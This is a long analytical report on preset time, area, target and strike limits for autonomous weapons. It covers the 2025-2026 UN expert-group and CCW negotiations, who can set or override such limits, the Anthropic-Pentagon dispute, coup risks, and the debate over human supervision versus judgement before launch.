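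| Text | Are the limits mandatory? | Who decides what is adequate? | Is supervision required too? | Any numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC recommendations, 2021 | Yes, under a new treaty | Left to the negotiators | Yes | No |
| US-led papers, 2022 and 2023 | No, they are possible measures | The state that uses the weapon | Not in every case | No |
| Expert group's draft, December 2025 | No, states "should" apply them | Nobody named | Not clearly, because of "and/or" | No |

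The Mines Protocol sets deadlines of 30 and 120 days for scattered anti-personnel mines. It would be harder to choose one deadline for both a ship's gun and a loitering munition, although negotiators could set a separate deadline for each class of weapon.

A separate clause in the December draft might have done more than the list of limits. It prohibits using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as the laws of war require in the circumstances. This would make a preset limit compulsory whenever nothing else was sufficient. For example, if a commander could confine a drone's effects only by setting a timer, the clause would forbid launching it without one.

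### Which weapons the limits would cover

A preset limit does not take a weapon out of the experts' definition. The definition, in the group's final report adopted on 4 September 2026, covers a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair, a Dutch diplomat, explained that the definition still applies if people choose a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects within that class to attack. The chair distinguished this from a "specific group of targets", which the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation.

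The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction between a type of target and a specific target group. Without that distinction, a state could avoid the rules by giving its weapon a short target list.

The definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. Sari examines the consequences in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The final text requires only that they operate together, which could include a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere validates it, and the nearest launcher fires. Sari points out that the combination of components may change with the circumstances, so it may be impossible to determine in advance.

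Preset limits would be harder to apply to a network of launchers than to a single drone. A time limit on a single drone starts at launch, but a network may run for months while launchers join and leave it. If each launcher had a limit of one strike and the network had no limit, the network could keep attacking as long as it had launchers left.

### What the experts removed

The experts weakened the draft in stages during 2026, and by July it no longer contained the limit to military targets. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked them to restore a restriction to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. The restriction would rule out the bus as a target even while it carried soldiers, because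 a bus is never military by nature.

The ICRC cites the December draft as an earlier version of this restriction, but that draft refers only to "military objects". A government could read this phrase to include a farmhouse that soldiers are using, so the ICRC's proposal is stricter than the wording the experts removed.

The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the Ottawa Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC argued that such weapons would endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and that police might start using them. Despite the July text's omissions, the ICRC considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027.

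The final session, from 31 August to 4 September, removed more from the draft. The Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 compared the adopted report with the June draft in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) and found that it no longer included the limit on the number of autonomous engagements.

The prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit had gone too. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited". It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require a military to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The United States objected that the clause duplicated another that already required lawful use. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law.

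Israel's objection shows that governments disagree about what existing law requires. That is a good reason to write the rule down, even if the clause only repeated existing law and removing it changed nobody's obligations. The clause also connected limits to whether an attack was legal more clearly than any other part of the draft.

According to 한겨레21, the adopted report also omits a requirement that these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel complained that some of these terms were unclear. Türkiye considered absolute predictability an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for predictable weapons. Predictability matters for preset limits because a commander can't choose a sensible area or period without some idea of what the weapon will do.

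It is less clear whether the experts kept another safeguard. The June draft barred significant changes to a weapon's target or mission parameters without human approval. The Korean comparison lists this rule among the deletions, but hours before the report was adopted, Türkiye was still recording its interpretation of a paragraph about authorised mission parameters. The experts may have deleted the rule that evening or kept a weaker version.

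The limits on target type, duration and area probably survived in some form. On 3 September the chair said part of the paragraph on control essentially followed the 2023 report, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Firm language was hard to agree on. The same transcript shows that the chair deleted a paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful weapons because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties.

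Delegations also disagreed over changing "human judgement and control" in the June draft to "control and human judgement" in the final text. Supporters of the older phrase feared that the new one would allow control without human involvement. In 2025, Pakistan had described judgement as deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. It described control as the ability to act on that judgement by starting, stopping or changing an attack. Setting a weapon's area, duration and target characteristics beforehand would count as control in this sense, although it does not let anyone stop an attack that is under way.

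### Who backs what

Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil delivered a joint statement by 42 states, which called the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states had since taken this position. Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted 66 parties to the convention among them. Midway through the November conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

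These counts don't measure support for any particular limit. A state could favour a binding treaty and still want each military to choose its own time limits. At the September session, Switzerland sought a "two-tier approach", which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It regarded the revised text as the minimum needed to move forward. Austria and Brazil regretted one of the deletions but were willing to work with the remaining text, and South Korea was generally ready to accept the text as it was.

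Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the United States and Russia oppose a new binding instrument and argue that existing law is sufficient. The American position is compatible with preset limits, since the Pentagon's directive requires weapons to stay within the time and area their commanders intend, but Washington objects to an international obligation to use such limits.

India has previously called a binding treaty premature, and it shared Russia's doubts about terms such as "explainable". Türkiye accepted the September report on the understanding that it created no new duties and did not require constant direct human control. It also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a treaty.

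China's position is harder to classify. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the others. The unacceptable kind included weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that have no human control at any point in their mission. A state could argue that a self-destruct timer counts as a way to stop a weapon, or that setting limits before launch counts as human control, so the ban might cover very few weapons that any military wants.

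### The decision of 21 November 2026

At the start of the November conference, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states supported finishing within one year, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a writer who favours binding rules. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s reporting, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading this push.

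The supporters gave up much of this during the last night. They first replaced the protocol with an instrument that would contain binding and non-binding provisions. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "including prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

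The conference therefore decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument's legal status is unsettled, and Løvold warns that opponents could use further delaying tactics at a future CCW meeting to stop it from becoming a binding protocol. The removal of the words "prohibitions and restrictions" matters for preset limits because a limit on time, place or type of target is a restriction. States can still propose such limits, but the mandate does not guarantee that the instrument will contain any.

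Press reports differed on whether this was progress. AFP's story, which The New Indian Express published as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), emphasised that talks would continue, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) emphasised what the majority had failed to get. Both are accurate. Governments had discussed these weapons under the convention since 2014, and they now have a mandate to draft an instrument. But either the United States or Russia can block the result, and the September session showed that a few objectors can remove a lot from a text with broad support.

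Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this successfully, and such a treaty could include compulsory limits without Russian or American consent. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia stayed out of both earlier bans.

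## Who can set, change or remove the limits?

A preset limit makes a weapon follow the wishes of whoever sets the limit. The manufacturer, the officials who approve the weapon, the mission commander and the operator may each set some of its limits and may be able to loosen them. Safeguards can stop outsiders and subordinates from changing a limit and can show who approved it, but a person with the proper authority can still enter an unlawful order as a limit.

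### Four people and one timer

Suppose the manufacturer of a search drone builds in a maximum search time of 120 minutes. The officials who approve the drone allow 60. The commander of a mission orders 40, and the operator, who has noticed traffic building up on a nearby road, enters 30. If each person can tighten the limits set higher up but not loosen them, the drone's search time is the smallest of the four:

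t = min(120, 60, 40, 30) = 30 minutes

The same rule applies to the other limits. The drone may strike only inside the area that all four people allow, and it may strike only the types of target on all four lists.

The rule fails if someone lower in the chain of command can change a limit set higher up, or if the higher limit isn't programmed into the drone. If the officials' 60-minute limit exists only in a document, the software would accept 90 minutes from a commander who forgot or ignored it. The Pentagon's directive requires officials to review most autonomous weapons, but it doesn't require anyone to program the conditions of their approval into the weapon.

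The table gives a plausible arrangement for such a drone.

| Who sets the limit | Example | Time needed to loosen it | Likely record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Maximum search time | Months for hardware, perhaps minutes for software | Engineering and contract files |
| Approving officials | No use in towns | Days to months | A signed decision, perhaps classified |
| Mission commander | A box 10 km square, from two to three o'clock | Minutes | The order and the mission file |
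| Operator | A shorter search or a smaller box | Seconds | A log, if the system keeps one |

A manufacturer's limit can disappear quickly if it depends on software, as DJI's block on flights in no-fly zones did.

Officials can also change the rules they work under. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by the research organisation Forethought, points out that the Pentagon could rescind Directive 3000.09 at any time. The deputy secretary can already waive the senior review in urgent cases. A limit in a statute would be harder to remove, because Congress would have to vote to change it.

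### Signatures, seals and logs

The simplest safeguard is to require two people to approve a weapon's settings. The second person may notice a wrong coordinate or refuse an improper order. This works best if the two don't both report to a superior who wants the settings approved.

Signing the mission file protects the settings against changes after approval. The planning computer uses a secret key to calculate a code, called a digital signature, from the contents of the file. The weapon carries a matching key that can check the signature but can't create one. If one digit changes after approval, the check fails and the weapon should refuse to launch. Designers can combine the two safeguards by making the weapon require two signatures. But a signature proves only that the holder of the key approved those exact numbers, so the weapon will still accept coordinates that someone typed incorrectly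 before signing.

Tamper resistance protects the electronics that enforce the limit. Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015) lists common methods, such as casings that only special tools can open, hard resin around the circuits, and software that erases itself if someone opens the device improperly.

The closest existing model in the survey is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons. In its simplest form, it has two sealed units, one inside the weapon and the other holding encrypted information that the weapon needs to work. The second unit releases this information only when it receives the right code, and neither unit is useful alone. The survey reports no known case of anyone detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. The lock is only part of the reason, because armies also guard nuclear weapons heavily and own far fewer of them than drones.

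A log should record who entered each limit, when, and what the previous value was. A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it strikes, so the planning station has to keep a copy of the log. Logs help investigators and may deter people who expect an investigation, but they can't stop a strike. Forethought wants governments to log their use of AI comprehensively and to designate the logs as federal records, which would make them harder to delete quietly.

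Limits built into hardware, such as a small fuel tank, take the longest to loosen, no matter who authorizes the change. This is a problem for an army that has a good reason to fly the weapon further.

### The HIMARS launchers

The United States has reportedly used a built-in limit to restrict an ally. In 2022 it began giving Ukraine HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. The launchers came with rockets that reach about 80 km, but HIMARS can also fire ATACMS, a missile with a range of up to 300 km. In December 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US had modified the launchers before delivery so that they couldn't fire long-range missiles. The *Journal*'s anonymous source said the aim was to reduce the risk of escalation with Russia. According to DW, the block would work even if Ukraine bought the missiles elsewhere.

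The modification reportedly covered every HIMARS the US provided, according to Task & Purpose's *US reportedly made sure HIMARS given to Ukraine couldn’t fire long-range missiles*. The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* reports that the US had delivered or promised 38 HIMARS by 23 November. The Russian state agency TASS, relaying the same newspaper story, adds that the changes affected hardware and software, and that the Pentagon, the White House and the Ukrainian military did not comment.

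The HIMARS case is a useful example of a limit that the user can't lift, even though the crew chooses each target and HIMARS is therefore not an autonomous weapon. The limit was crude because it restricted the type of missile, not where it could land. A launcher 20 km from the border could still hit targets 60 km inside Russia with its ordinary rockets, while ATACMS could have reached 280 km inside. For targets within range of the ordinary rockets, Washington had to rely on Ukraine to respect its wish that American weapons strike only inside Ukraine.

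The US later changed its mind and sent ATACMS, which Ukraine first fired in October 2023. Presumably, someone had reversed the modification or Ukraine had used launchers without it. The limit had depended on American policy throughout, and Ukraine could influence it only by persuading Washington of its military needs.

### Time and place locks for shoulder-fired missiles

Suppliers have an even stronger reason to restrict shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, which can bring down airliners and may still work after the supplier's alliance with the recipient ends. In the 1980s the US delivered several hundred Stinger missiles to Afghan resistance groups. It later offered $100,000 or more for each one returned, and recovered only a few dozen, according to the Small Arms Survey.

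Syrian rebels wanted anti-aircraft missiles to use against Russian and Syrian government jets. Fortune (2016), citing *Foreign Policy*, reported on a plan to supply them only if the missiles had a mechanism that restricted where and when they worked. Anthony Cordesman of CSIS had proposed a similar mechanism in 2012. A chip would detect the weapon's location and disable it in the wrong area, and a clock would disable it at a set time unless someone entered a code to extend its life. The Daily Beast describes a stricter design in which the missile can't arm until an outside authority permits it.

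The practical objection is that a satellite receiver may delay firing. A Stinger's battery gives 45 seconds of power, and operators train to activate, track and fire within 10 seconds. A receiver that has been switched off in storage may need 15 minutes to determine its position, 20 times the battery's life. A receiver in daily use needs at least 30 seconds, which leaves at most 15 for everything else. One on standby responds almost at once, but it needs its own battery, which soldiers would have to keep charged.

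A time lock is much easier to build than a location lock, because a receiver can pick up the time from a satellite in under a millisecond and compare it with a stored expiry date. The Small Arms Survey suggests checking a missile's location at a field depot, where staff would renew its authorisation every few days. Soldiers could then fire without waiting for a location check, but the lock would not check where the missile was at the moment of launch.

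According to the survey, the equipment that renews the authorisation will probably stay in the country that made the missile, under the control of the manufacturer or the government. If an authorisation lasts a week, the supplier can disarm its ally within a week by not renewing it. That may be the whole purpose of the arrangement when the recipient is a rebel group, but a government that buys missiles to defend its capital would have good reason to refuse such terms. This question of authority may be harder to solve than the engineering, according to the survey.

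Robert Drolet, a retired general who managed the Army's Stinger programme in the late 1980s, opposed sending the missiles to Syrian rebels even with a lock. He told PBS that it was "too risky" because a failure would spread the most effective weapon of its kind, and he doubted that engineers could finish a lock in time. His objection is sound when a lock is used to justify a transfer that would otherwise be too dangerous, but weaker when locks are added to missiles that armies will buy anyway.

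Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates arms-export controls, agreed to put launch controls in new shoulder-fired missiles as the technology became available, provided that the controls didn't make the missiles less effective for lawful users. As of 2015, no such missile appeared to have a secure launch control. ExecutiveGov (2020) reported that the Dutch researcher Jos Wetzels had told a conference in Germany about technology designed to disable the missiles outside a set area.

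### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The United States has objected to a supplier's restrictions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies must allow the military "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its contract exclusions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

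Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. But he said that today's AI was not reliable enough for them and that they needed "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". He added that the department had not accepted the company's offer to work with it on reliability. Fortune (2026) reported the company's complaint that the Pentagon's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either exclusion.

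Preset limits would not have settled the dispute, because Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. An unsupervised drone confined to an empty area for ten minutes would still fit that definition, though his statement leaves open whether tight limits could one day count as proper guardrails.

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about whether it could. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September an appeals court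 in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

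The majority's concern applies to any limit that can end a mission. A commander can plan around a timer that stops a drone after 40 minutes, but not around an undisclosed one. A contract exclusion is different because the customer knows in advance what the product is not for. Amodei's statement describes such exclusions and does not mention a switch for stopping operations already under way. A company has a good claim to refuse a sale for a use it considers unsafe, but a much weaker claim to intervene in a battle.

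### The memorandum's terms for suppliers

The presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, is meant to rule out such intervention. It requires national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

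These terms clearly forbid a remote off switch that the manufacturer could use at will. They also seem to forbid a geofence that only the manufacturer can edit, unless the government has agreed to it. A timer that the military ordered and can reset should be acceptable, since it gives the manufacturer no power over the weapon. It is less clear whether the terms forbid a permanent limit in hardware. The phrase about approval may apply to everything on the list or only to modifications. If it applies only to modifications, the government could not approve a manufacturer's power to block use.

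As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They may make exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads the requirement as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. On that reading, a company could lose its contracts over an exclusion like Anthropic's even if it had no technical means of enforcing it.

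The terms restrict companies and adversaries but not officials, so they don't stop a commander from widening a geofence or a minister from ordering a new target list. They shift control over the limits to the government without specifying who in government should have it.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, contains separate assessments by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memo leaves open whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what a system may lawfully do, and argues that Congress should. Horowitz welcomes the memo's emphasis on commanders' accountability, but warns that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances.

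### When the order is unlawful

Suppose a president who has lost an election orders armed drones to attack protesters. An officer draws a geofence around a square in the capital, sets the period from six to eight in the evening and chooses a target profile that matches people. Two loyal officers sign the file. The signatures are genuine, the drones stay inside the geofence and stop at eight, and the log is accurate, so every safeguard has worked even though the drones attacked protesters. International rules may offer little help either. The Mines Protocol, for example, does not cover riots and other internal disturbances.

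Armies have traditionally had another check, which is that a leader needs many people to carry out an order and some of them may refuse. Forethought cites South Korea in 2024, when various commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Weapons that need few people weaken this check. If an operation needs 50 people and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is

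0.95^50 ≈ 8%

If it needs only two people, the chance is about 90%. Real refusals aren't independent, because soldiers watch what others do, and a single refusal may not stop an operation, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. It also recommends that governments buy these systems from several suppliers, so that one company's systems can't decide the outcome of a coup. It further calls for rules that prevent AI systems from assisting with coups. NSPM-11 also favours several suppliers, but its stated reason is to avoid dependence on any one of them.

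A limit on number can also apply to a commander instead of a weapon, by capping the force that one person can direct. The cap has to cover the whole chain of command, because if each of ten colonels may activate 50 drones, a general who commands all ten can use 500. Forethought suggests a similar cap, along with approval by several parties and geofencing, to make it harder to use autonomous weapons against domestic opposition. The United States might lose little in most wars by geofencing certain weapons out of its own cities, but Ukraine could not accept such a limit because it is fighting on its own territory.

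The main objection to such locks is that they slow legitimate defence. The first officer can't get a second signature if the second officer is dead or out of contact when missiles arrive. Forethought's article acknowledges that some of its rules may slow the adoption of AI, and favours safeguards that don't significantly reduce military capability.

Much of the conflict disappears if the strictness of the lock depends on the type of target. A ship's gun that can fire only at incoming missiles is of little use in a coup, so its crew could have standing permission to switch it on. Adding people to a target list or moving a geofence into a city can usually wait an hour with little military harm, so a government could require signatures from outside the commander's chain of command for those changes.

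## Can preset limits replace a person who watches and can intervene?

Preset limits can replace a supervisor when almost nothing relevant can change between launch and strike, as with a missile that searches an empty stretch of sea for five minutes. They can't replace one for a drone that spends a day over a town. Supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though, because an enemy can jam the operator's link, and an operator with too many decisions to make may approve strikes without checking them properly.

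### What a supervisor does

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats interacting with a weapon during use as a separate form of control from limiting the weapon or its surroundings. A person watching a mission can do five things relevant to this question. In the table, "part" means that a limit prevents some of the wrongful strikes a good supervisor would prevent.

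| Supervisor's task | Time limit | Limit on place | Limit on type of target | Cap on strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the situation has changed | Part: less time for a change | Part: avoids places that change fast | Part: excludes targets whose status changes easily | Part: fewer strikes afterwards |
| Catch a misidentification | Part: fewer encounters | Part: fewer lookalikes | Part: stricter match | Part: fewer repeats |
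| Weigh civilian harm against military gain | Part: avoids busy hours | Part: avoids civilians | Part: can carry a preset ceiling on harm | No |
| Stop a malfunction | Part: ends it late | Part: if the fence still works | No | Part: ends it after a set number |
| Answer for the result | No | No | No | No |

A shorter time limit leaves less time for circumstances to change. If relevant changes happen at random, once every 12 hours on average, the chance of at least one is about 0.7% in five minutes, 8% in an hour and 86% in a day. A commander can also choose a quiet place and a type of target, such as warships, whose status rarely changes. Neither choice helps if the two sides agree a ceasefire. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN talks, gives this example and accepts that a strike after a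 ceasefire could be "unintended" even if it hits an authorised target. A tank would still be the right type of target and inside the permitted area, so only the time limit or a cap on the number of strikes reduces the harm.

A narrow target profile is the only preset limit that reduces misidentifications by making the weapon examine an object more strictly. But the weapon can't use its profile to find an error in that profile. A supervisor can find the error with other information, such as a list of friendly flights or a view from a second camera, but not if they see only the software's label. If the commander picks an area with nothing that resembles the target, there are few misidentifications to catch.

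Weighing harm is harder to automate. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop* (2013), propose giving the weapon a maximum acceptable level of civilian harm for each type of target. They consider it generally reasonable, in intense fighting, to accept harm to one civilian to destroy an enemy tank. A drone with this limit would not attack if it detected two civilians beside the tank.

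The ceiling works only if the drone counts correctly. Suppose three civilians are near the tank and the sensor detects each of them 80% of the time, independently. The chance that it counts no more than one is

0.2³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² ≈ 10%

so about one such strike in ten would go ahead. If the three are inside a house, the drone may count nobody. The ceiling also fixes the tank's military value in advance, although destroying the same tank gains less when the enemy is close to defeat. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that a ceiling nobody can adjust would have to be very conservative.

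A cap on the number of strikes doesn't determine whether each one is proportionate. The ICRC interprets the law as requiring every strike to be proportionate, while allowing a commander to consider how it contributes to a larger aim, such as disabling an air-defence network. A disproportionate strike is therefore unlawful even if it falls within the cap, and exceeding the cap doesn't in itself make a proportionate strike unlawful.

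When a weapon malfunctions, a timer or counter eventually stops it, and a geofence may contain it if the fault hasn't also disabled the fence. A limit on the type of target doesn't help if the fault is in the recognition software. A supervisor could stop the weapon sooner if the off switch doesn't depend on the part that failed.

### Who answers for a strike

A preset limit cannot be held responsible for a strike, because courts punish people. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) warns of an accountability gap, in which a commander escapes liability for a weapon's actions because it operated independently and the commander could not have prevented them.

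Schmitt (2013), then chairman of the international law department at the US Naval War College, had already answered this objection in *A Reply to the Critics*. He argued that someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is responsible for them, and that an operator is also responsible for sending a weapon that can't tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two mix. The United States takes the same view in its 2018 paper, denying that machines are "intervening moral agents" between a commander and a strike.

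Schmitt's answer works well for reckless launches but less well for a careful commander who has bad luck. In one of Schmitt's examples, an attacker reasonably expects a strike to kill five civilians and it kills fifteen. The attacker has not broken the rule on proportionality, because the rule applies to the expected harm, not the actual harm. The same is true of a supervised strike, but a supervisor who saw the other ten people arrive would have to justify going ahead. Without a supervisor, nobody makes that decision. There may not be a legal gap in the strict sense, but an unsupervised strike leaves fewer decisions for anyone to answer for.

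### The case for judgement before launch

The American position depends on a distinction between judgement and control. According to the 2018 paper, an operator who controls every function of a weapon but "reflexively" presses a button to approve its recommendations exercises little or no judgement, while personnel who set when, where and how a weapon may use force can exercise a great deal. *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), an American statement at the UN talks, adds that the laws of war require distinction, proportionality and precautions, but not "human control" as such. The United States regards control as one useful way to meet those requirements.

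In some cases, planning can provide nearly all the control needed. The 2018 paper describes a weapon that can operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex. If the whole complex is a military target, using the weapon there is much like shelling it with artillery, and nobody expects a gunner to approve the path of each fragment. The paper also argues that taking control away from people can prevent accidents. The US Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger passes.

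Schmitt and Thurnher explain that people put their judgement into an autonomous weapon by setting thresholds for civilian harm and for doubt about a target's identity. The software compares its readings with these thresholds, and breaks off the attack or asks for guidance if a reading exceeds one. The thresholds work like rules of engagement, and Schmitt and Thurnher expect militaries to make them stricter than the law requires because no person is present. The decisive judgement comes when a commander orders the weapon into battle, because a threshold that is reasonable on an active battlefield may be unreasonable in a quiet district. A machine can also take risks that a soldier wouldn't, such as holding its fire until someone shoots at it.

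According to Schmitt, existing law provides a further safeguard by prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon when a human-controlled one would probably cause less civilian harm, would be as likely to succeed, and would not put its operator at significant risk. A commander who has a supervised drone available and a good communications link to it might therefore have to use that drone. The same reasoning counts against a total ban, since an autonomous weapon may sometimes be the less harmful option.

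Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge the main weakness of their argument, which is that the risk of results the commander did not anticipate grows with the time since a person last programmed the weapon. Underwater, or where jamming is common, the launch will most likely be the last chance to exercise judgement. Their argument is therefore much stronger for a five-minute search than for a day-long one.

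The United States (2020) also says autonomy can be used to engage specific targets that the commander did not know about when activating the weapon. Such a weapon can carry out the commander's general intention, such as destroying radars, but the commander has formed no view about the particular radar it strikes or the people beside it. The American position has nonetheless changed little. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American negotiators refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

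### The case for limits and an off switch

The ICRC agrees that commanders must make their legal assessment before activating the weapon, but argues that instructions issued in advance can't be sufficient precautions on their own, because the law also requires attackers to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Merely having a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism doesn't satisfy that duty either.

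The ICRC's best argument is that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have made possible. A military couldn't excuse that failure by explaining that nobody could have intervened because the weapon acts too fast or has no link to an operator. If a slower weapon with an operator was available and would have reduced civilian harm, the attacker may have had to use it. This is close to Schmitt's rule on the choice of weapons, but the ICRC draws a stronger conclusion about design, which is that users should be able to monitor the weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time.

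It is less clear how strictly the ICRC insists on having a person who watches and can intervene. In a paper for the talks, the ICRC (2019) called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements". In its 2025 position paper, it asks for them "to the maximum extent feasible" and accepts an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism where they are not feasible. The ICRC kept a similar alternative in 2026.

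The exception is narrower than it looks, because the ICRC's other proposed limits would still apply, including the one that keeps these weapons away from civilians, and would leave an unsupervised weapon much less opportunity to do harm. But the word "feasible" leaves room for evasion, since an army that buys cheap drones without communication links can truthfully report that supervising them is not feasible. The ICRC's comparison with other available weapons prevents this only if the army also has a better weapon, so its procurement officers could decide whether supervision is feasible years before any commander considers it.

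### The case for a decision on each attack

In 2016 Human Rights Watch called for humans to control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations", and for a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without such control. It argued that people can make judgments that software can't. Judging whether someone is a legitimate target often depends on tone of voice or body language, and judging whether civilian harm is excessive depends on reason and experience. It also made the moral argument that a person can feel the weight of taking a life and may hold back, whereas a machine can't understand what a death means.

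The Ottawa Treaty is a precedent for requiring a person's decision at the moment of firing. It bans anti-personnel mines but exempts munitions that a soldier fires by command, even though the explosive may be identical.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* also argues, on more practical grounds, that human input at earlier stages can't substitute for control in use. It adds that militaries may need to run autonomous weapons at human speed. That would make a ship's gun much less useful against incoming missiles, because its advantage is that it reacts faster than a person.

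Human Rights Watch now accepts more flexibility, and agreed at consultations in May 2025 that "absolute human control is not required" (Human Rights Watch, 2025). It argued that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, but it did not dismiss preset limits, whose effectiveness it said depends on how far ahead someone sets them. In September 2026, it asked governments to keep both operational limits and the ability to deactivate a weapon in the draft text, as components of human control (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). It still wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but its position on weapons that target objects is now fairly close to the ICRC's.

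Another objection to relying on preset limits is that armies may not keep to them in later missions. Supporters of cluster munitions used to say that armies could fire them safely at tanks in a desert, but states that owned them went on to use them repeatedly in cities and towns. An army could likewise send a drone approved for the open sea to a harbour, and a geofence wouldn't prevent this because the army would redraw it. This is a good reason to regulate which weapons armies own as well as how they use them, but it applies to supervised drones too.

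### To whom does it become apparent?

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to call off or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but Schmitt considers the article's rules on precautions customary law, which binds every state.

The duty is easy to apply to a pilot who sees a school bus pull up beside the target, but if a drone has no link and nobody is watching, it is much less clear to whom anything could become apparent.

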